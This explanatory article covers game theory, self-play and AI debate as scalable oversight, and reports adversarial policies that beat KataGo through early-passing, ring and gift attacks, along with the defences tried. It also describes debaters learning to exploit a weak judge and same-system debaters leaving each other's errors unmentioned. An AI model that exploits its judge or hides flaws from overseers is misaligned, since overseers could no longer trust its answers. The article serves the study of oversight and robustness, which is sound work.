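# Debate and adversarial argument as a way to solve zero-sum games

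## Zero-sum games, self-play and judged argument: the basic ideas

AI debate is a proposed method for getting trustworthy answers from AI systems that know more than the people questioning them. Two systems argue about an answer, a judge with less knowledge than either picks the winner, and training rewards the system that won. The debate is a zero-sum game because one side wins exactly when the other loses. Proponents hope that the best strategy is to tell the truth. Mathematicians have studied zero-sum games since the 1920s, and computers now play many of them better than any human. Two very small games, one with stones and one with coins, illustrate most of the theory that debate relies on.

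### Players, payoffs and strategies

A game, in the mathematical sense, consists of players, the choices open to them, and a payoff for each player at every possible ending. In a two-player zero-sum game, the two payoffs add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Chess is zero-sum if a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. Chess tournaments instead award 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a draw, so the payoffs add up to 1 and the game is called constant-sum. Subtracting ½ from every score makes it zero-sum again without changing the best moves.

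Holzman (2012), in *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games*, defines a strategy as a complete set of instructions for every situation in which the player may have to move. In chess, one strategy for each player determines the whole game, so a referee could play it out without the players.

In a game of perfect information, such as chess or Go, each player knows every earlier move when choosing the next one. In a game of hidden information, which textbooks call "imperfect information", at least one player must choose without knowing something that has already happened. Examples include poker and any game in which both players choose at the same moment, since neither sees the other's choice before making their own.

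### Four stones

Two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile of four, and whoever takes the last stone wins. Can the first player force a win?

We can find out by working backward from the end of the game. A player who faces one or two stones takes them all and wins. A player who faces three has to leave one or two, and the opponent takes the rest, so three stones is a lost position for whoever must move. A player who faces four can therefore win whatever the opponent does. The winning strategy is to take one stone, leaving three, and then take everything that remains on the next turn.

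Game theorists call this method backward induction. Ferguson's lecture notes, *Game Theory*, apply it to a game in which players take turns removing up to three chips from a pile of 21. The lost positions are the multiples of four, so the first player takes one chip to leave 20, then leaves a multiple of four after each later turn until no chips remain.

Von Neumann showed that the same reasoning covers every game of perfect information without chance moves in which the number of moves is limited and the result is a win, a loss or a draw. In any such game, either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw. (Holzman's survey credits him with the theorem, which is usually named after Zermelo.) The game therefore has one correct result, and every match will end in it if neither player makes a mistake.

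That correct result is the value of the game, meaning the payoff the first player gets when both sides play optimally. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the four-stone game has value 1, and the same game with three stones has value −1. Finding the value tells us whether the first player can force a win, and two perfect players would find it by playing the game.

A game can have a value that nobody knows. Backward induction has to visit every position, and chess has far too many. Sometimes a proof gives the value but not the strategy that achieves it. In Hex, two players take turns colouring cells on a board of hexagons, each trying to connect two opposite sides, and a draw is impossible. Karlin and Peres (2016), in *Game Theory, Alive*, prove that the first player can always win, but the proof doesn't show which moves to make. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player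 could colour a random cell and then copy that strategy, because an extra cell never hurts. Both players would then win, which is impossible.

### Matching pennies

Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails and then show it. If the coins match, Even wins a penny from Odd. If they differ, Odd wins a penny from Even. The table lists Even's payoffs.

| | Odd shows heads | Odd shows tails |
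|---|---|---|
| **Even shows heads** | +1 | −1 |
| **Even shows tails** | −1 | +1 |

Backward induction doesn't work here because neither player moves last. Any fixed choice loses once the opponent learns of it. For example, if Even always shows heads, Odd will always show tails and win.

Suppose instead that Even shows heads with probability $p$. Against heads, Even's average payoff is $p-(1-p)=2p-1$. Against tails it is $1-2p$. One of these is negative unless $p=\tfrac12$, when both are zero. So a fair coin flip is the only strategy that guarantees Even an average payoff of at least 0, and the same calculation applies to Odd. Odd gains nothing by learning that Even is flipping a coin. The value of the game is 0. A strategy that chooses at random with set probabilities is called a mixed strategy, and one that involves no chance is called a pure strategy.

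Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 extends this to every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies. Write the first player's payoffs as a table $A$, let $x$ be the probabilities with which the first player chooses among the rows, and $y$ the second player's probabilities for the columns. The first player's average payoff is then $x^{T}Ay$, and the theorem is

$$\max_x \min_y \; x^{T}Ay \;=\; V \;=\; \min_y \max_x \; x^{T}Ay .$$

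On the left side, the first player commits to a mixed strategy, and the second player, knowing it, picks the most damaging reply. On the right side, the second player commits first. The order can matter if players are limited to pure strategies. In matching pennies, for example, whoever reveals a choice first loses. Mixed strategies remove this disadvantage because the first player has one that earns at least $V$ on average against any opponent, and the second has one that concedes no more than $V$ on average.

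The best mix of moves is often uneven. Karlin and Peres give the example of a right-footed penalty kicker who scores half the time if kicker and goalkeeper both go left, 80% of the time if both go right, and always if they go different ways. The kicker should go left with probability 2/7 and right with probability 5/7, which gives a 6/7 chance of scoring whichever way the goalkeeper dives.

Poker players bluff for a similar reason. Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, analyse a tiny game that can serve as a model of poker, in which one player is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand and the opponent cannot see which. If the player never bluffs, every raise reveals a strong hand, and if the player always bluffs, the opponent profits by calling every time. With the payoffs in the paper, the best plan is to bluff at random on half of the weak hands.

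### Equilibrium and dominance

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. In matching pennies, the players are in equilibrium when each chooses heads or tails by flipping a coin.

In games that are not zero-sum, finding an equilibrium may not settle how to play, because different equilibria can have different payoffs. Turocy and von Stengel describe an internet provider choosing between high and low quality and a customer choosing whether to sign a contract with an exit clause. High quality with a signed contract and low quality with no contract are both equilibria, although the second is worse for both players. In a zero-sum game, every equilibrium has the same payoff. Karlin and Peres also prove that the equilibria are exactly the pairs in which both players use optimal strategies. Solving a zero-sum game therefore means finding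 its value and strategies that guarantee it.

A dominant strategy meets a stricter test: it must be at least as good as any other strategy *whatever* the opponent does. The winning strategy for four stones is dominant because it always wins, and no strategy can do better. The coin flip in matching pennies is optimal but not dominant. If Odd always showed heads, Even would earn a penny a round by always showing heads too, but would earn nothing on average by flipping the coin.

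To get honest behaviour from self-interested players, it is better to make honesty a dominant strategy than only an equilibrium one. Sealed-bid auctions can do this, and the idea carries over to zero-sum games even though auctions are not zero-sum. Suppose the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding less than the object is worth to you never lowers the price you pay and may lose you a bargain. Bidding more changes the result only when it makes you pay more than the object is worth to you. So bidders who know what the object is worth to them can bid that amount without guessing what the others will do. If honesty is only an equilibrium strategy, a player can count on it being best only if the opponent also plays as the theory predicts.

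### Self-play

Most interesting games are too large to solve by hand or by exhaustive search, and the main alternative is self-play, in which a learning system plays against copies of itself. After each game, training makes the winning kind of play more likely and the losing kind less likely. The opponent improves as much as the system does, so it never becomes too easy to beat, and nobody has to supply expert examples. If training reaches a point where neither copy could do better by changing its play, the two are in equilibrium and both are playing optimally. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed AI debate, relies on self-play to approximate optimal play and cites its record in Go (where AlphaGo Zero learned this way), chess, shogi and the video game Dota 2.

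Training may not reach such a point, even in matching pennies. If Odd drifts towards heads, Even learns to show heads, so Odd switches to tails and Even follows. This cycle can continue indefinitely without the players settling on the coin flip. Irving and colleagues describe a similar cycle in debate, where the systems learn to be honest, lose the ability to counter dishonesty because they no longer encounter it, and then lose to the next dishonest argument.

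### Work that is too hard to grade

Self-play needs a way to decide who won. In Go, the rules decide. Most tasks people want an AI system to do have no such rules, so people usually judge the results instead, which works up to a point. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how much a person can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture, and the system can learn by imitation. Other tasks are too hard for a person to perform but easy to assess. For example, hardly anyone could steer a simulated robot through a backflip, but anyone can see whether it landed one. For a third kind of task, answers can have flaws too subtle for a person to notice. A second system could point out these flaws, but its criticism might have flaws that are just as hard to see, and so might any criticism of that criticism.

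Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, observe that training on human approval of each move could not have produced AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaGo Zero, because some of its moves looked strange or wrong to experts. A system trained on those experts' approval would have learned to avoid those moves.

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker supervisor judge the work of a more capable AI system. In debate, one such method, the supervisor judges an argument about the answer, which is meant to be easier than judging the answer directly.

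### A game as an argument

Kovařík and Carey suggest that an ordinary board game can be read as a debate. In a Go match, each move is an argument for the claim "my strategy is the better one", and whoever wins the match wins the debate. Irving and colleagues give the example of a beginner who asks AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero, for the best move in a position. The beginner can't assess the answer, but a second copy of AlphaZero can show the strongest countermove, the first copy can answer that, and so on until the game ends and the beginner can count the points to see who won.

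The beginner has seen one line of play out of an astronomical number. It is good evidence about the others only because both players were trying to win and were good at it. The four-stone game is small enough to check this. It can run in five ways, and the second player wins two of them, each time after a blunder by the first. A spectator who saw one of those two games and assumed the players were experts would wrongly conclude that the first player cannot force a win.

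The debaters' opposed interests matter as much as their skill. Kovařík and Carey warn that if both debaters could earn reward at once, they would have reason to keep quiet about each other's errors.

It is easy to read a game as an argument, but AI debate needs to start from a question and build a game whose winner reveals the answer. Whether that works depends on three further questions.

Few problems are naturally contests between two players, but some can be turned into one. Kovařík and Carey call this conversion "problem gamification" and cite examples from combinatorics and theorem proving, though they concede that they do not know how widely it applies.

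The minimax theorem guarantees that a finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, but it doesn't provide a method for finding it. Adversarial play may not solve the game either, because training may cycle through strategies without converging, or produce players so unequal in skill that the stronger one wins even when arguing for the wrong answer.

The judge may not pick the right winner. Kovařík and Carey compare debates about a system of equations, a Go match, a choice of restaurant and a choice between two immigration policies. Anyone can check who won in the first two, so the most convincing answer is also the correct one, but in the other two a compelling lie may beat the truth. The debaters' reward depends only on the verdict, so if the judge has a weakness, training will teach them to exploit it.

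## Go: strong play from self-play, with a winner anyone can check

Go is a two-player game whose rules always determine a winner, so it can be used to test whether adversarial play solves a game. Programs trained largely by self-play have beaten the best human players since 2016, but those wins don't show that the game is solved. In 2022, researchers trained programs that beat one of the strongest Go programs almost every time, even though the new programs lose to human amateurs.

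### Why Go is the model for debate

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by filling the last empty intersection next to it. Either player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which many computer programs use, each player scores one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each intersection in an empty area that touches only their stones. White also gets a few points for moving second, usually including a half point to prevent a tie.

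Counting the score at the end of a Go game takes patience but no skill. Judging a move in the middle of the game is much harder because the board allows roughly $10^{172}$ positions, so a beginner must rely on one game between strong players as evidence about the whole tree of possible games. Irving and colleagues treat AlphaZero as a working example of debate in which the rules of Go replace the human judge. Its success gives them hope that debaters can become far more capable than their judges.

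### How AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learn

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the top professional Lee Sedol by four games to one. Experts had expected play at that level to take at least another ten years, according to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026). AlphaGo began by imitating human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), used no human games and started from random moves, and AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi. Both programs combine a neural network with a search through possible continuations.

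The network takes a position $s$ and produces two outputs. One is a probability $P(s,a)$ for each legal move $a$, used as a first guess at which moves are good. The other is a number $v$ between −1 and 1 that estimates the final result for the player whose turn it is. Neither output is useful until the network has been trained.

The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of continuations one position at a time. It starts at the current position and walks down the tree, at each step choosing the move with the highest value of

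$$Q(s,a) \;+\; c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)} .$$

Here $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried move $a$ in position $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the average evaluation of the positions it reached that way, from the point of view of the player choosing the move. The constant $c$ sets how much the search explores. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the averages along the path. Each walk counts as one "visit", and the number of visits per move played measures how much a program searches before choosing. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 in its training games.

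Suppose a position has two legal moves, A and B, with network probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and let $c=1$. After 100 visits the search has tried A 91 times, with an average evaluation of 0.1, and B 9 times, with an average of 0. Move A scores $0.1 + 0.8\times 10/92 \approx 0.187$ and B scores $0 + 0.2\times 10/10 = 0.2$, so the search tries B next although A has done better so far. If B's average stays at 0, its score drops to about 0.183 and the search goes back to A. A promising move gets most of the attention, but the search keeps checking the alternatives. (Researchers have also used this kind of search on a logic puzzle recast as a two-player game.)

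To generate training data, the program plays complete games against itself and runs a new search before every move. For each position it stores the share of visits $\pi_a$ that each move received, and, once the game is over, the result $z$, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

$$(z-v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi_a \log P(s,a),$$

plus a small penalty on large network weights. The first part pulls the evaluation towards the actual result. The second pulls the network's first guess towards the moves that the search preferred after looking ahead. The program then plays more games with the updated network, and the loop repeats.

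KataGo's developer explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that the loop can improve play because the network is stronger with search than without it. Training teaches the network to reproduce, without searching, what the search took many visits to find, and the improved network then guides the search to better moves. The only outside information is the rules of the game, which determine the legal moves and the result.

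After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. AlphaZero later beat Stockfish, then the leading chess program, losing six of 1,000 games. David Wu's KataGo, a free program from 2019, uses a similar loop with changes that let it train with much less computing power. Volunteers have run KataGo on their own computers since 2020, and its training site lists more than 95 million self-play games.

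People can no longer compete with KataGo on even terms. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes a match in which Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, received a two-stone head start and extra time. He won two of the three games.

### Strong play is not a solution

A winning record against every known opponent doesn't solve a game, since a solution must hold up against every possible one.

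Researchers call a solution weak if it gives the value of the game and a strategy that achieves it from the starting position. A strong solution gives the best move in every legal position, including those that arise only after a mistake. In the four-stone game, "take one stone, then take all that remain" is a weak solution. A strong solution also covers the case where the first player wrongly takes two stones and the second player should take the other two.

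James Allen and Victor Allis independently solved Connect Four in 1988 and found that the first player wins. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced in 2007 that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw, after running computations on and off since 1989. Their solution is weak because the proof needs only a small fraction of the game's roughly $5\times10^{20}$ positions. Hiroki Takizawa weakly solved Othello in 2023 and found that it is also a draw.

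Go has been solved only on very small boards. Erik van der Werf's program solved the 5-by-5 board in 2002, showing that Black can capture everything. The 9-by-9 board, which beginners use, is still unsolved. KataGo's developers publish large "opening books" of its analysis for that board. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that the main lines still look like draws, but some positions deeper in the tree have flipped from winning to losing since the 2024 edition. These changes show that the books contain very good estimates rather than a solution.

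A weak solution has to work against bad players as well as good ones. Self-play tests this poorly, because a program that trains against itself mostly faces sensible moves. The relevant measure is *exploitability*, which is how much more than the value of the game the best possible opponent could win against a given player. It is zero for an optimal player. Nobody can calculate the exploitability of a Go program, but anyone who finds an opponent that beats it has established a lower bound.

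### The programs that beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such an opponent by training a program, the "adversary", to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, the "victim". The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. The researchers could run the victim's network on any position but did not use its weights.

The adversary's training loop resembles AlphaZero's, with two main changes. First, the adversary plays KataGo instead of a copy of itself, and learns only from its own moves, since the aim is to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Second, during the tree search, the usual selection rule chooses the adversary's moves, but KataGo's own network chooses KataGo's. The adversary therefore plans against the moves KataGo would probably make, which may be quite different from the best replies.

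A new adversary with random weights would lose every game to KataGo and learn little. So Wang and colleagues first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as its win rate rose. They later gave KataGo more search as well.

The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The adversary secured a small corner and scattered a few hopeless stones through KataGo's much larger territory. Human players would normally agree to remove those stones and award KataGo the game. But under the Tromp-Taylor rules, KataGo had to capture them to score the empty points around them. It passed before doing so, and the adversary then passed too and won on points.

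A simple restriction on when KataGo may pass stopped this trick completely. Wang and colleagues repeated their training against the restricted version, and the new adversary found a weakness unrelated to passing. The adversary leads KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. The adversary captures the whole ring at once and wins. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

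More search helps KataGo, but not enough. The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these games:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (network only, with the passing restriction) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, it takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. An optimal player who took Black and White equally often would win at least half of its games against any opponent, so KataGo is far from optimal at all these settings.

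This adversary took more computation to train than the first, about 14% of that used to train KataGo. It beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats, so the results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Some researchers had argued that such cycles fade as players improve, so that among very strong players the better one nearly always wins. KataGo's losses are strong evidence against that.

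One of the researchers, a skilled Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to use the ring attack without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked, independently run KataGo bot. He also won a game after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start. The world's best professional needed a two-stone head start to play KataGo evenly. Other people have since used the same attack to beat several other leading Go programs.

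Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without training against either. Those rates are low, but a player this weak should win almost no games against these programs. Wang and colleagues also cite Timbers and colleagues, whose adversary won 90% of games against a replica of AlphaZero playing without search and 65% when the replica used 800 visits per move.

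### Three defences

From December 2022, KataGo's developers tried to counter ring attacks by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions where one was under way. By May 2023 the old adversary hardly ever won. Wang and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the attack.

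A follow-up paper, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), tested whether a more serious effort would do better. Go looked like a favourable place to try because the programs are far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and a human teacher can easily explain to a novice how to avoid the ring attack.

The study first examined the developers' remedy after it had been running for longer. KataGo's December 2023 network never lost to the original adversary, but a retrained adversary won 65% of games against it at 4,096 visits. The research group FAR.AI reports in *Beyond the Board* that the retrained adversary won 27% at 65,536 visits. After the developers added examples of the new attacks to the training data, Tseng and colleagues retrained their adversary again, and it won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

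They also found a "gift attack", which involves no ring. KataGo gives up two stones in a line of play that relies on capturing one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network's input marks the moves the rule forbids. The gift attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, though it works less well than the ring attack when KataGo searches more.

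The second defence was an arms race. Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against an adversary until it stopped improving, trained the adversary against the hardened KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. The researchers then trained a separate adversary outside the arms race. With less than 5% of the defended program's computing budget, it won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence made this attack harder against a program with time to search.

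The third defence used a different type of neural network. KataGo and similar programs used convolutional networks, which analyse the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local test for whether a group is safe, and that this test fails on large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch through self-play. It reached the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals. An adversary retrained against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

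These results rule out the convolutional network as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that only plays an equally strong copy of itself, which evaluates positions the same way, is unlikely to explore strange positions. If both copies misjudge rings, neither will learn to attack them. The evidence is indirect, and the researchers allow that a much deeper transformer or another design might still remove the weakness.

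Their results are more encouraging for known attacks, since training a program to resist a fixed attack takes little compute. In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that faster ways to generate varied attacks might eventually make a Go program secure.

### Has anyone repaired it?

Later work has reduced the weakness, but no published work seems to show that anyone has removed it. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated convolutional and transformer layers in one network. On 24 recorded games from the original ring adversary, the attack's success rate fell from 70% for a purely convolutional network to 24% for the mixed one. This is useful evidence that the mixed network evaluates rings better, but only weak evidence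 that it would resist new attacks. The defended versions of KataGo also did well against old adversaries, but then lost to newly trained ones.

KataGo's training site announced stronger networks in March and April 2026 without claiming that they fix the ring attack. KataGo has since released networks based on transformers, and AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that they misread complicated fights less often. That might help with rings too, but the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained was also vulnerable, so switching to transformers doesn't by itself show that the weakness is fixed. Training a new adversary against the 2026 networks would be a convincing test.

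The program could also train against a varied population of opponents, including some trained specifically to find its weaknesses, instead of only its latest copy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two such methods, league training and PSRO, in a different two-player game. Both made players harder to exploit than ordinary training against a single fixed opponent did, but a newly trained attacker eventually beat every one of them more than half the time. Other methods aim directly at a Nash equilibrium and have worked in poker and Stratego, where players hide information from each other, but it isn't clear how well they would do in Go.

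### The judge made no mistake

One could partly blame the judge for KataGo's losses to the early-passing trick, because human players would have scored those games differently. In the ring attack, the adversary captured KataGo's stones and finished with more points, so a better judge would have reached the same verdict, and KataGo lost because self-play hadn't solved the game.

This weakens the inference from one game to the whole game tree. An amateur who saw the adversary beat KataGo would wrongly conclude that the adversary was the better player, and a hundred more games would only strengthen that belief. The result would also mislead the amateur about the position. If KataGo was ahead before its blunder, the claim "KataGo can win from here" was true, yet KataGo lost while defending it. An honest AI debater with a similar blind spot could lose to a false argument even if the judge assessed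 every statement correctly.

In debate, as in AlphaZero's training, the two sides are usually copies of the same system. That creates a different danger, because if neither copy can detect a flaw in an answer, neither will point it out, and the answer will seem to have survived a fair contest. KataGo's blind spot was also hard to notice. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019 as an opponent and to analyse games, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the blind spot before them.

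Training an adversary is a better test than watching self-play, but a failed attack doesn't prove that a program is safe. During the arms race, three of the nine hardened versions of KataGo held up fairly well against the adversaries trained to beat them. The last adversary beat all three, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training.

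## The Highest Safe Rung puzzle: turning a mathematical question into a game

Go is already a game, but for most questions someone has to build the game first, a step Kovařík and Carey call problem gamification. Logicians have a general method for turning precisely stated mathematical questions into games. Xu and Lieberherr (2019), in *Learning Self-Game-Play Agents for Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, applied it to a puzzle about ladders and breakable jars, and their program learned to win the resulting game by playing against itself. The puzzle is simple enough to solve by hand, so we can check every step.

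### From statements to moves

Two players can argue about the statement "for every number $x$ from 1 to 3, there is a number $y$ from 1 to 3 such that $x+y=4$". The opponent, who denies the statement, picks $x$. The proponent, who defends it, sees $x$ and picks $y$, and then anyone can check whether $x+y=4$. The statement is true, so the proponent can always win by answering $4-x$.

Reversing the order gives "there is a $y$ such that, for every $x$, $x+y=4$". This statement is false, because the proponent now has to pick $y$ first and the opponent can always win by choosing an $x$ for which $x+y \neq 4$.

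The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka extended this idea to every statement of first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics. Xu, Kadam and Lieberherr (2021), in *First-Order Problem Solving through Neural MCTS based Reinforcement Learning*, list the moves:

| Form of the statement | What happens |
|---|---|
| There is an $x$ such that… | The proponent picks $x$ |
| For every $x$… | The opponent picks $x$ |
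| A or B | The proponent picks which one to defend |
| A and B | The opponent picks which one the proponent must defend |
| Not A | The players swap roles and continue with A |
| A basic fact, such as $1+3=4$ | The game ends, and the current proponent wins if the fact is true |

A statement is true exactly when the proponent has a winning strategy. Suppose the current statement is true. If it begins "there is", the proponent can pick an $x$ that works. If it begins "for every", any choice by the opponent leaves another true statement. The same goes for "or" and "and", so the proponent can keep the statement true until only a basic fact remains. If the statement is false, the opponent can keep it false in the same way. Removing a "not" switches the statement between true and false, but the players also switch sides, so the same player can still win.

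The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* traces the idea to the philosopher Charles Peirce, who in 1898 explained the difference between "every" and "some" as a difference in who chooses the object. It points out that the players must be able to see each other's moves. Suppose the opponent secretly picks 0 or 1, and the proponent wins by picking the same number. This is matching pennies again, so neither player can force a win, even though for every $x$ there is a $y$ equal to it.

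### Games about proofs

Hintikka's game tests whether a statement is true, but logicians have also designed games that test whether someone can prove it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains one of them, by Paul Lorenzen, as an oral exam. A student who has to prove "A or B" may choose which to prove, but if the task is "A and B", the examiner chooses which one the student must prove. The student, called the proponent, has a winning strategy exactly when the sentence is a theorem of intuitionistic logic, in which a proof of "A or B" must establish one of the two.

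Japaridze's *In the beginning was game semantics* goes further by treating every formula as a task that a machine performs against an uncooperative environment. An ordinary true sentence is a game with no moves, which the machine has already won. "Not" swaps the roles of machine and environment, as in Hintikka's game, but "or" has two versions. In one, the machine must choose one of the two component games and win it. In the other, it plays both games at once and needs to win only one.

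Japaridze's example is chess on two boards, with the machine playing White on one and Black on the other. The machine needs to be good at chess if it has to choose one board, but if it can play on both, it only needs to copy each of its adversary's moves onto the other board. Both boards then show the same game, so the machine wins on one of them (counting draws as wins for Black).

Japaridze also proves that a mechanical procedure can turn any proof in one of his logical systems into a winning strategy for the corresponding game, but someone has to find the proof first. Xu and Lieberherr tried the other direction. They had a program find the strategy by playing, then used the result to answer the mathematical question.

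### Jars and ladders

You have $k$ identical jars and may make $q$ test drops from the rungs of a ladder. You can reuse a jar unless it breaks. Jars survive a drop from the highest safe rung or any rung below it, and break from any rung above it. They may break even from the first rung, in which case no rung is safe. What is the tallest ladder on which you can always find the highest safe rung?

Write $G_{k,q}(n)$ for the claim that $k$ jars and $q$ drops are enough for a ladder with $n$ rungs. Xu and Lieberherr give the formula

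$$G_{k,q}(n) \;=\; \exists\, m \in \{1,\dots,n\}:\; G_{k-1,q-1}(m-1)\;\wedge\; G_{k,q-1}(n-m),$$

where $\exists$ means "there is" and $\wedge$ means "and". The first drop is from rung $m$. If the jar breaks, you have one jar fewer and must search the $m-1$ rungs below. If it survives, you still have all your jars and must search the $n-m$ rungs above. Either way you have used a drop. The claim is true if $n=0$, since there is nothing left to search, and false if rungs remain but you have run out of jars or drops.

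Let $N(k,q)$ be the number of rungs on the tallest ladder that works. It consists of the rungs you can handle below the first drop, the rung you drop from, and the rungs you can handle above it:

$$N(k,q) = N(k-1,q-1) + 1 + N(k,q-1).$$

We can now work out the answer for two jars and three drops. With one jar you have to start at the bottom and go up one rung at a time, because if you skip a rung and the jar breaks, you can't go back to test it. So $N(1,1)=1$ and $N(1,2)=2$. With two jars and one drop you can handle only one rung, so $N(2,1)=1$. Then

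$$N(2,2)=N(1,1)+1+N(2,1)=1+1+1=3,$$
$$N(2,3)=N(1,2)+1+N(2,2)=2+1+3=6.$$

The plan for six rungs is to drop the first jar from rung 3. If it breaks, the next drop is from rung 1 and then, if the second jar survives, from rung 2. If the first jar survives, the next drop is from rung 5, then from rung 4 if it breaks or rung 6 if it doesn't.

### 127 or 128?

A ladder with six rungs has seven possible answers, because the highest safe rung could be any of the six or none. The 2019 paper seems to confuse the number of rungs with the number of answers. With seven jars and seven drops, its printed formula gives 127 rungs, but its table of solutions gives 128, and the experiments also use 128.

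The table contains the sums

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{q}{i},$$

which count the possible answers. Each sequence of results with at most $k$ breaks in $q$ drops identifies one of them. For two jars and three drops, this gives $1+3+3=7$. For seven jars and seven drops, it gives $2^7=128$. When Xu and colleagues restated the puzzle in 2021, they wrote $m$ where the earlier formula has $m-1$, which fits a count of possible answers. So "$n=128$" in the experiments most likely means a ladder with 127 rungs.

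The discrepancy doesn't affect what the program learned, but it illustrates a risk of gamification. A perfect player would answer 127 in the printed game and 128 in the game in the table, and would deserve to win either way. If the translation from question to game is slightly wrong, neither skilled players nor an accurate judge will correct it.

### The proposal and the refutation

The full question asks for the largest $n$ that works, which in logical form is

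$$\exists n:\; G_{k,q}(n)\;\wedge\;\bigl(\forall n'>n:\ \neg G_{k,q}(n')\bigr).$$

In words, some $n$ works and no larger number does ($\forall$ means "for every" and $\neg$ means "not"). Hintikka's rules turn this statement into a game with two phases.

In the proposal phase, the proponent names a number $n$. The opponent isn't allowed to agree, and must attack it as either too large or too small. If the opponent thinks $n$ is too large, they accept it for the next phase and make the proponent defend it. If they think it is too small, they propose $n+1$ instead, and the players swap roles, so the player who raised the number must defend it. The opponent doesn't need to consider anything larger than $n+1$, since a plan for a taller ladder would also work on a shorter one.

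In the refutation phase, the current proponent names a rung to test and the current opponent decides whether the jar breaks. They continue until no rungs are left or the jars or drops run out. The opponent doesn't have to fix the highest safe rung in advance. Hintikka described the opponent in his games as a hostile Nature. That idea suits this puzzle well because a plan that always works has to survive the worst possible luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the idea as unconvincing in general.

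Suppose the players have two jars and three drops. A proponent who names 5 rungs loses, because the opponent raises it to 6 and follows the plan above. A proponent who names 7 also loses. If the first drop is from rung 4 or higher, the opponent breaks the jar. At least three rungs then remain, but one jar and two drops can handle only two rungs. If the first drop is from rung 3 or lower, the opponent lets the jar survive. At least four rungs then remain, but two jars and two drops can handle only three. A proponent who names 6 can win whichever attack the opponent chooses, so the winning opening move is the answer to the puzzle.

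### What the program learned

Xu and Lieberherr trained a program on this game with the same kind of tree search that AlphaZero uses. It had one neural network for proposals and another for refutations. In each round of training, the program played 100 games against itself, updated its networks, and then played against its previous version. Because the solution was known, they could check each move, and they counted it as correct if it kept a winning position winning.

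The experiment covered the whole game only for seven jars and seven drops, with numbers up to 130. The program learned to play correctly after about 80 rounds, or roughly 8,000 games of self-play, whereas filling in the table by hand takes 49 additions.

The researchers also tested the refutation phase alone. With $n=128$, the proponent learned the only winning plan, which is to halve the remaining possibilities with every drop. No winning plan exists for $n=129$, and the proponent never found one however long it trained. Two tests with three jars and seven drops also matched the theory's predictions. In the $n=128$ game, the search visited at most about 35% of the 4,257 possible states, and fewer once the proponent had learned the plan.

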